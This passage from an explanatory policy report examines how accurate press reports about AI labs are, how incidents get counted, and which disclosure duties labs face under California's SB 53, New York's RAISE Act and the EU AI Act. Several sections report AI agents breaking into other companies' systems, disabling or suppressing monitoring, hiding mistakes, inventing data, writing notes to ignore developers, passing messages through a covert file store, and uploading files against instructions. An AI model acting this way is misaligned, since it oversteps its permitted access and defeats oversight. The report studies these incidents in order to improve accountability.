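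Maier then followed 1,220 flawed stories from ten newspapers and found that the papers corrected 23 of them, just under 2%. In 130 cases the source had told the paper about the error, but those complaints led to only four corrections, as Maier wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*.

The lack of a correction is little evidence that a story is right. According to Slate, about 69% of 3,600 sources replied, and roughly 49.1% of the stories they reviewed had an error. Among the stories that the papers never corrected, the share was about 48.6%.

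A weakness of these studies is that they take the source's word for what was wrong. Tillinghast found in *Newspaper Errors* that reporters disputed most of the mistakes sources alleged. Maier's correction study partly avoids this problem by counting only errors in hard facts, such as names and addresses. An Irish study summarised by Porlezza and colleagues independently fact-checked 54 newspaper items and found errors in 29, a similar rate. Most of the errors in Maier's sample were minor, such as a wrong age or job title.

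Publishing more corrections can mean that a news outlet is catching more of its errors. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine in 2004, and Slate plausibly attributes the rise to the paper's invitations to complain rather than to sloppier reporting. When the American broadcaster NPR adopted a tougher corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

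Maier's percentages don't transfer directly to reporting on AI labs. They are about 20 years old, and people quoted in a local paper could easily spot mistakes such as a misspelled name. Usually only a lab and its employees, who owe it confidentiality, know whether a story about its safety tests is right. Labs also employ people to complain about unfavourable mistakes, so papers probably correct far more than 2% of those. Nobody inside has the same motive to report a mistake that flatters the company, and outside critics usually lack the documents. Uncorrected errors may therefore tend to favour the labs.

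### Scoops and unnamed sources

Research on business scoops offers a closer comparison to AI reporting. *Rumor Has It*, by Ahern and Sosyura, examined 501 press rumours of company takeovers from 2000 to 2011 and found that 167 of them (33%) were followed by a public bid for the target within a year. The Wall Street Journal's rate was slightly higher, at about 39%, according to Talking Biz News. This test can miss accurate rumours, because real talks can collapse before anyone announces them. Takeover rumours are also partly forecasts, whereas most reports about labs concern things that have already happened, so the result does not imply that two thirds of scoops about labs are false.

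The features that predicted accuracy are more useful than the overall rate. Rumours came true more often when the reporter was older, had studied journalism and specialised in the target's industry, and when the article gave details such as a price. They came true less often when the text used more words like "maybe" and "appears", or when the target was a famous company with a valuable brand. Ahern and Sosyura suspect that newspapers will print a weaker story if it concerns a well-known company. OpenAI is now such a company, but specialists write many of the important stories about it. Vague wording is a less reliable warning sign when the speaker has good reason to be careful, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when discussing Microsoft's test in India.

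Unnamed sources can also promote an institution's official account. *Use of anonymous sources to report on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, a thesis on four American news organisations, found that their unnamed sources were often government officials, and that relying on them reinforced the official account. The thesis examined how journalists used these sources and did not measure how often the sources were right. The unnamed source in a story about an AI lab could equally be a worried engineer or an executive whose version suits the company.

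### How each channel corrects itself

News articles change a good deal after publication. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) reports that, in a sample of 9,051 documents, each later version adds about two sources. Most updates may be improvements, but unless the outlet adds a note, readers can't tell whether an update added material or corrected an error. Fox Business covered the October dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The page's metadata show that it was changed 77 minutes after it was created, but not what changed. The edit may have only fixed a typo. Some news sites "scrub" a bad story, removing it without explanation.

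Vox's dated notes on its exit-agreement stories were much better practice, and academic journals usually do better still. For example, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) corrected their article on deaths caused by police 16 days after it appeared. Their separate, dated notice, *Correction*, identified the wrong sentence and printed the right one.

Even a clear correction helps only the people who see it, and people who read the story elsewhere may not. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) describes a study in which seeing a correction improved people's understanding of the facts but lowered their trust in the outlet. According to an executive summary in Columbia Journalism Review, news websites put far more effort into spreading questionable claims than into checking them.

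On forums, authors can edit their posts and anyone can reply underneath. After Oliver Habryka reworded his claim about Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, later readers could see the objection, his apology and the new wording in one place. A newspaper can't easily show all of this together, but the correction still didn't reach people who had already read the post and didn't return to it.

X has a formal correction system called Community Notes, which lets users propose notes on posts. A note appears under the post if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. In August 2025 Elon Musk wrote that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in its App Store. A note pointed out that DeepSeek had done so that January. The system works well for claims like this, which anyone can check with a link. It works much less well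 for a claim that a lab ignored a warning, because the people rating the note have no way to know whether the lab did.

Companies also revise their own documents and choose which changes to announce. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it published a list of the main changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list omitted a cut in its commitment to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He could find this only by comparing the old text with the new. Forum edits are the easiest of these changes to follow, and unannounced changes to a long policy are probably the hardest, although the policy matters more than a forum post.

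### One scoop, many headlines

The 501 rumours in Ahern and Sosyura's study produced 2,142 articles, more than four each. To find where a rumour began, the researchers followed citations back to an article that cited no other outlet, then searched the preceding week for anything earlier. Readers can trace a story about a lab the same way, often in only two or three clicks. For example, Sinkewicz's article on the OpenAI dismissals leads back to The Wall Street Journal.

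People often mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. To use invented numbers, suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. One such report raises the probability to 75%. Three independent reports would raise it to about 96%, but three articles that repeat one report leave it at 75%. Copying also spreads errors. Porlezza and colleagues cite German research in which about 90% of news-agency reports were correct, and newspapers reprinted the faulty ones without fixing them.

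Compilations make the origin of a claim harder to see. In June 2025 two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, which they called the "most comprehensive collection to date" of concerns about the company's leadership and culture. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that it drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and that news outlets had already published much of it. The collection saves a policymaker weeks of searching through scattered material, but a claim is no more likely to be true because it is included.

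Nolan's Fortune article shows how one journalist's reporting can reach readers through several publications. It takes remarks critical of Altman by Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever from an Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao, and accusations by two of Anthropic's founders from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Someone who read all three would be relying on Hao's reporting each time. She may well be right, but the claims depend entirely on her sources.

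Retelling can also add details. In a 2025 article, Nolan writes that Altman's initial firing "was attributed to" concerns about his leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety". The board's announcement in November 2023 didn't mention safety. Later testimony partly supports the connection, but a reader of the article would wrongly think that the announcement had included it.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

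Only published stories can be corrected, but a method ecologists developed for counting animals can help estimate how many incidents are missing. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If few of the fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many more than they have seen.

Two incomplete lists of incidents can play the part of the two catches. Suppose one group has recorded 20 incidents at AI labs and another, working separately, has recorded 15, with 5 on both lists. The first list therefore contains a third of the second group's incidents. If those are a fair sample of all incidents, the first list should contain about a third of the total as well, which makes the total about 60. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the number they share and N for the total, the formula is:

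N ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The lists name 30 different incidents between them, so about 30 more are on neither.

Lum and Ball (2015) derive the formula in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*. They stress its main assumption, which is that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. The assumption fails if the second group copies entries from the first. In this invented example, the true total is always 60.

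| Entries the second group copies | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Together, the two lists name the same 30 incidents in every row. Copying increases the overlap without adding any new incidents, and by the last row the formula suggests that none are missing. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call copied entries "precaptured", as if some fish from the first net had been set aside and counted again in the second.

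Lists can also overlap too much without copying, if both compilers tend to notice the same kinds of case. In Lum and Ball's example of killings by American police over eight years, one official list had 3,620 deaths, another had 3,385, and 1,681 were on both, so the simple formula gives about 7,290 in total. But 26 states had found the cases for one of the lists only through the media, and a killing that made the news was probably more likely to reach the other list too. Lum and Ball raised the estimate to about 10,000, based on the overlap they had seen in homicide records from five other countries, which would mean that nearly half of the killings were on neither list.

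The estimate can also be too high. If reporters avoid incidents that a company has already announced, because those are no longer scoops, the lists will overlap too little. However, Lum and Ball have found that most lists overlap too much in practice.

News coverage is sometimes nearly complete, and much more so than official records. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared a list that The Guardian compiled from news reports with official death records for 2015. It estimated that the newspaper's list included 93% of deaths caused by police, while the official records counted only 45%. The official count was low largely because the people certifying deaths often failed to mention the police.

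Coverage of AI labs may be lower, though. A killing leaves a body and usually a local news story, while an agent that gets round a restriction during an internal test may leave only a log file. If the company keeps that file to itself and no employee talks, the incident can't reach either list, and the formula's estimate leaves out such incidents.

More lists and more elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. Jones and colleagues used three official lists to estimate how many people in England had serious drug problems. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowing how cases passed from one list to another could help researchers choose between them.

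### What the incident databases miss

The two best-known public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also had 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

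The overlap formula would work badly on this pair of databases. Both rely mainly on news articles, probably many of the same ones, which would make the estimate too low. The OECD's software may also list one incident several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart. These duplicates would push the estimate up, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles an incident must clear to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If 80% of the incidents reaching each hurdle cleared it, an invented and rather generous figure, only about 26% would clear all six. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral clears them easily, but an incident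 involving an unfair credit-scoring system in a country where few people speak English may fail at the second because nobody recognises AI as the cause.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with American financial regulators, except Google's owner Alphabet. That may reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how closely reporters watch OpenAI as much as how the company behaves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event for anyone to report. None of its cases includes a child's own account.

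The most important gap for safety at the labs is technical incidents in which nobody was hurt, because near misses are often the most useful warnings. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that pursue hidden aims, argues that databases built from news reports tend to miss these incidents because they favour human stories and measurable harm. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need to establish the cause.

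The number of entries in the AI Incident Database depends partly on who has time to submit them. Only 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the number of articles attached to an incident often reflects one prolific volunteer's effort. One such volunteer stopped searching when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

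Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public excitement about AI increases the number of reports, while growing familiarity reduces it, and suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger problem. Companies' own figures, like the Axios count of incidents, also depend on how hard somebody looked.

A single company statement can outweigh all other reports in a count of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 entries included only six individual cases and three reports of safety tests. Almost all the rest of the count came from three entries that each described many conversations, one of which relied on a statement by OpenAI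 about its users. The jump suggests that the press had been unable to see many such conversations. It doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous that year, although they may have.

A random sample of a lab's test logs would be a far better second list than another collection of news stories. If outside reviewers found 15 incidents in such a sample and the public knew about 5 of them, the public would know about roughly a third of the incidents in the logs. This estimate would hold whether or not the other incidents were newsworthy.

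## What have policymakers done with informal reports, and what must labs now disclose?

Officials have mostly started from what insiders and reporters had already published, often with no power to check it. A government could instead order a lab to hand over a sample of its test logs. California and the European Union have also passed reporting laws, but when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, the incident did not trigger California's reporting requirement.

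### The letters of 2024

In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman questions based on press reports and OpenAI's own promises. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research, and whether it would refrain from enforcing its non-disparagement agreements. Altman replied on X on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and had voided the non-disparagement terms.

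His answer on computing power changed the promise from superalignment research, the subject of OpenAI's original pledge, to "safety efforts". That term can include routine work such as keeping abuse off ChatGPT, so OpenAI could meet the new version while devoting very little computing power to superalignment. The senators had asked about the company's intentions, and his reassuring reply did not show whether reports that the superalignment team never received its share were true.

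In August, Republican senator Chuck Grassley instead requested copies of OpenAI's agreements. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that these agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Requesting copies was a better test, because the text of a contract shows what it forbids. The 2024 exit release explicitly allowed people to give information to government agencies, so the complaint, if correct, must have concerned other agreements or subtler restrictions. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year.

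Warren and Trahan's letter, also from August, relied on The New York Times for its account of Microsoft's unapproved test in India. Microsoft had admitted the test by then, so the claim was safe to repeat, but it was the newspaper that had checked it. OpenAI did not have to answer any of these letters.

### From the exit agreements to SB 53

California's legislature was already considering SB 1047 when the exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter became public. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened over the bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues responded with eight principles, including whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. Insiders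 also influenced the process directly, since two reviewers of the draft, Helen Toner and Miles Brundage, had left OpenAI.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote the narrower SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law forbids labs from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. OpenAI's exit agreements probably helped inspire this clause, although nobody has documented the link. Legislators had little need to verify reports of those agreements, because the contracts were online and OpenAI had acknowledged them. But they couldn't verify the Right to Warn letter's broader claim that labs were withholding important information about risks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate that missing evidence.

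Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. But MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, wrote that the law protected contractors. It seems to have described an earlier draft by mistake, and a contractor who relied on its summary could lose a job.

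### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry it began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The document requests suggest that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened. It is unclear which published claims prompted the inquiry or how accurate they have proved.

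California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on the 30th and sued it on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper monitoring.

Much of the case rests on facts that OpenAI had published or confirmed. The number of agents in the Hugging Face attack and the missed warnings were in the August reports. Bonta also cited two later OpenAI publications, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In early October, the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder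 to supervise as they become more capable. Labs may conclude that openness helps prosecutors, but a lab that stays silent risks the more serious accusation of a cover-up.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports that OpenAI, in response to the subpoena, also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public had therefore been told of at most about a third of the admitted cases. The true share may be lower, because the state says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

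The figure needs the same caution as Axios's tens of thousands of incidents, because nobody has published OpenAI's definition of losing control or the number of tests. Eighty attacks on other companies would be much more alarming than eighty uploads of harmless files. But unlike Axios's figure, this one comes from OpenAI's admission to a law enforcement agency, and OpenAI had no motive to inflate it.

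Other parts of the complaint remain untested. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but may not yet be able to prove. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which internal documents could establish fairly easily. It also blames the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, an interpretation that even full access to OpenAI's email might not settle. The state also quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning is a forecast, and quoting it in a lawsuit does not make it more reliable.

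OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. It told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge should be able to resolve this disagreement easily by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

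The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, but courts sometimes count each misleading statement or each person who saw it. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and that order would probably matter most for safety.

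Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The state had said that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

### The duties compared

Three sets of rules matter most for the leading labs. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed one of them, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but its duties don't start until January 2027. Illinois has a similar law. The table gives the terms Hochul agreed with the New York legislature.

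The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can sign its Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments, to show that they comply. OpenAI has signed the full code.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
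| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | Serious incidents, including security breaches and harm to people, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
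| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and pre-release reports; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | Safety frameworks; a yearly report from the office | A summary of the safety framework, where needed; no incident reports |
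| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) is the source for California's thresholds, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* is the source for its deadlines.

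A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, an invented but realistic figure, could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, which is 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a lab that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident, though the lab might still worry about the publicity.

Under all three laws, incident reports go to officials but not to the public. California exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share their contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The yearly public summary will combine incidents and leave out names, so a reader might learn that five serious incidents took place in 2026 but not whether they all happened at the same company.

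California does give officials regular information about models that a lab uses only internally. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. A company can propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries may be the most valuable part of the law for policymakers, because the most capable models spend months inside the labs before release. They are also confidential, so outsiders can't judge how informative they are.

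### What the rules produced in 2026

Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, found that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German wiki. This is because the California law, as amended, requires labs to report losing control of a model only if it causes death or physical injury, and no one is known to have been hurt in any of these cases. An earlier draft did not require harm and might have covered several of them.

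Deception is the only reporting trigger that doesn't require harm. A lab must report a model that deceives it to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This arguably covers the Hugging Face attack, because some of the agents disguised what they had done, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. OpenAI could respond that nothing the agents did made a catastrophe, as the law defines it, materially more likely.

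OpenAI's October disclosure fits this trigger better because the agents that disabled monitoring were working inside the company, apparently on real tasks. If they used deception to do it, OpenAI would have had to decide within 15 days whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether OpenAI filed one or whether the state agreed with its decision.

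Europe's rules have a lower computing threshold and cover security breaches in which nobody is hurt, but they apply only to models on the European market. The Act's definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. As Constantin pointed out, the rules may therefore not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, so OpenAI may still have owed the AI Office a report about it. If so, the five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI says it recognised its agents, and the public had already known about them for four days by then.

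The German wiki shows the limits of both laws. OpenAI said publicly in September that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what its developers want. The Next Web replied in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had signed a standard, the European Code, but conceded that a dormant website full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of its categories. OpenAI's excuse was therefore partly right, because the absence of a rule explains why it had no duty to report the wiki, but it doesn't explain why the company chose to say nothing.

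A narrow reporting trigger also means officials miss early warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents getting onto the internet. If that had been reportable within 15 days, officials would have heard by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. They might have done nothing, as OpenAI did, but they would have had time to ask questions.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones and for following existing standards. It also argues that the reports will help policymakers improve the rules later. Focusing on demonstrated risks is reasonable for bans, since a ban aimed at an imaginary danger can do a lot of damage. The case is weaker for a reporting duty, which requires some paperwork from a company. And if the reports are meant to help policymakers learn, a narrow trigger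 is a drawback, because officials most need to hear about near misses and the law excludes most of them.

In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The change may be sincere, but OpenAI had also just suffered a scandal that it would disclose anyway, so a stricter rule would now hurt it less than it would hurt a competitor with undisclosed incidents. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill, which would have required outside auditors. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In November, the Carnegie review listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still had to achieve. Its writers know the subject well, but not all of them are detached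 from it. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Labs started publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, and SB 53 has made part of this compulsory. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. But each company writes its own framework, so the requirement to follow it is only as strict as the commitments the company chooses to make.

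AI companies' safety promises are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside it is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

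The researchers scored what each document promises, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is careless. They warn that actual practice may be better or worse than the promises. They also concede that the scores involve judgement and that a young industry could hardly match nuclear power. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than the scores themselves, because some AI company had already promised to follow each practice behind the higher figure.

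Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53 a Californian company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore have given labs a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, because a company's lawyers will prefer promises that nobody could prove it had broken.

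OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the EU. Its processes apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI describes most of the framework's risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. It promises to analyse each incident, decide whether the law requires a report and, if so, file it on time. The company therefore makes the first decision about whether officials hear of an incident. It expects to learn of some incidents from the press.

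Outsiders can still check a lab's conduct against its published promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. People on forums have long done this kind of close reading, but now a broken promise can lead to a fine. Whether OpenAI broke the law is unresolved. Only the attorney general can bring a case for the fine, and OpenAI could argue that its framework promised less than the group thinks.

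The accusation also supports a prediction by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). SB 53 is meant to produce structured disclosure, but the group warned that it includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions to enforce it.

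### The White House accord

The accord that OpenAI's president signed at the White House in late September 2026 promises an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. An auditor could check many of the claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, depending on who chooses the auditor, what it may see and whether it can publish. Anthropic had already promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that reviewed OpenAI's incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

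The same article also reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that prominent organisations on both the left and the right had written to ask for it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has kept to the framework.

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI created its reporting procedure in direct response to a news story. Reuters reported on the German wiki on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a disclosure framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, along with reports on six incidents.

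Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected safety incident, which the safety and alignment teams then review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer and have no fixed limit. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing when it isn't sure how important an incident is.

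The table lists the six incidents, with a judgement about whether somebody outside OpenAI could have found each one.

| What the models did | Could outsiders have found it? |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Astra model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore developers' messages; OpenAI found 27 such notes | No |
| During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data | No |
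| A model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and then made up company earnings it couldn't find | Possibly, from other services' logs |
| Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user | Yes |
| Models in separate training runs used an internal file store as a message board | No |
| Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files | Yes |

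Half of these incidents would probably have stayed secret if neither OpenAI nor one of its employees had revealed them. None seems to have hurt anyone, so California law probably didn't require OpenAI to report them. Disclosure from inside the company therefore has a real advantage over both press coverage and the law. The headline slightly overstates how new the incidents are, because OpenAI had already described agents using an internal message board when it explained the Hugging Face attack.

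The timing is less impressive. OpenAI wrote in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it had observed the behaviour in the last six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident, one of the uploads, to October 2025, which makes the event lag about 11 months. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the upload only in the spring of 2026, in which case its monitoring had missed it for at least four months. Otherwise, OpenAI's description of the period was wrong.

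The procedure is only partly structured disclosure. It sets deadlines for reporting to the public, but staff have to judge what counts as misalignment worth reporting. It is also unclear when the time limits begin. If they begin when reviewers assign a case to a track, a case could wait in review for weeks without missing its target. Cases that involve other organisations will generally go on the slow track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. The incident that led OpenAI to write the procedure involved somebody else's wiki, so it would probably have had no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an early notice in such cases, but it hasn't promised to.

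It is unclear whether OpenAI has met its targets since then. Its October disclosure about disabled monitoring shows that it kept publishing, but how quickly it published this one depends on when an employee first raised the problem. More than 50 of the incidents that OpenAI admitted to California were still missing from the public count on 16 November. Any that staff had flagged by late October and put on one of the two faster tracks should have been public by then.

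The missing cases may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have put most of them on the slow track, given the state a broader count than it uses for publication, or decided that older incidents didn't fall under the new procedure. A list of all 80, with the date staff flagged each one and the track they chose, would show whether OpenAI kept its promise.

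## What would a disclosure system need in order to replace leaks and press reports?

A disclosure system would have to routinely produce dated lists of incidents, even when a company would rather keep quiet. Nine requirements follow from things that went wrong between 2022 and 2026.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| A trigger that doesn't wait for harm | California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents injured nobody |
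| A clock that starts at discovery | An OpenAI team saw agents using a secret message board in May 2026, and the public heard about ten weeks later |
| Counts with denominators | Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents without the number of test runs |
| A public register of commitments in their exact words | Critics accused labs of breaking a promise to Britain that nobody could find in writing |
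| An interim report and a final one | OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack answered one of six basic questions |
| A log of corrections | Microsoft withdrew its denial about testing GPT-4 in India, and some readers never found out |
| Notice to affected third parties | OpenAI took four weeks to tell an Australian agency about a break-in at the agency's own website |
| Records open to an independent checker | Only OpenAI's records of who used which chips could settle the dispute over its computing pledge |
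| Protection for staff who talk to evaluators | OpenAI fired METR's technical contact, who says the reason was how he communicated with METR |

### How the rules would work

A workable reporting trigger would be based on what the model did. A lab would report whenever a model entered a system or account outside its task, disabled or deceived its monitoring, or carried on after being told to stop. Staff can usually establish these facts from a log. It is much harder to decide whether an episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is the judgement California's rule on deception requires.

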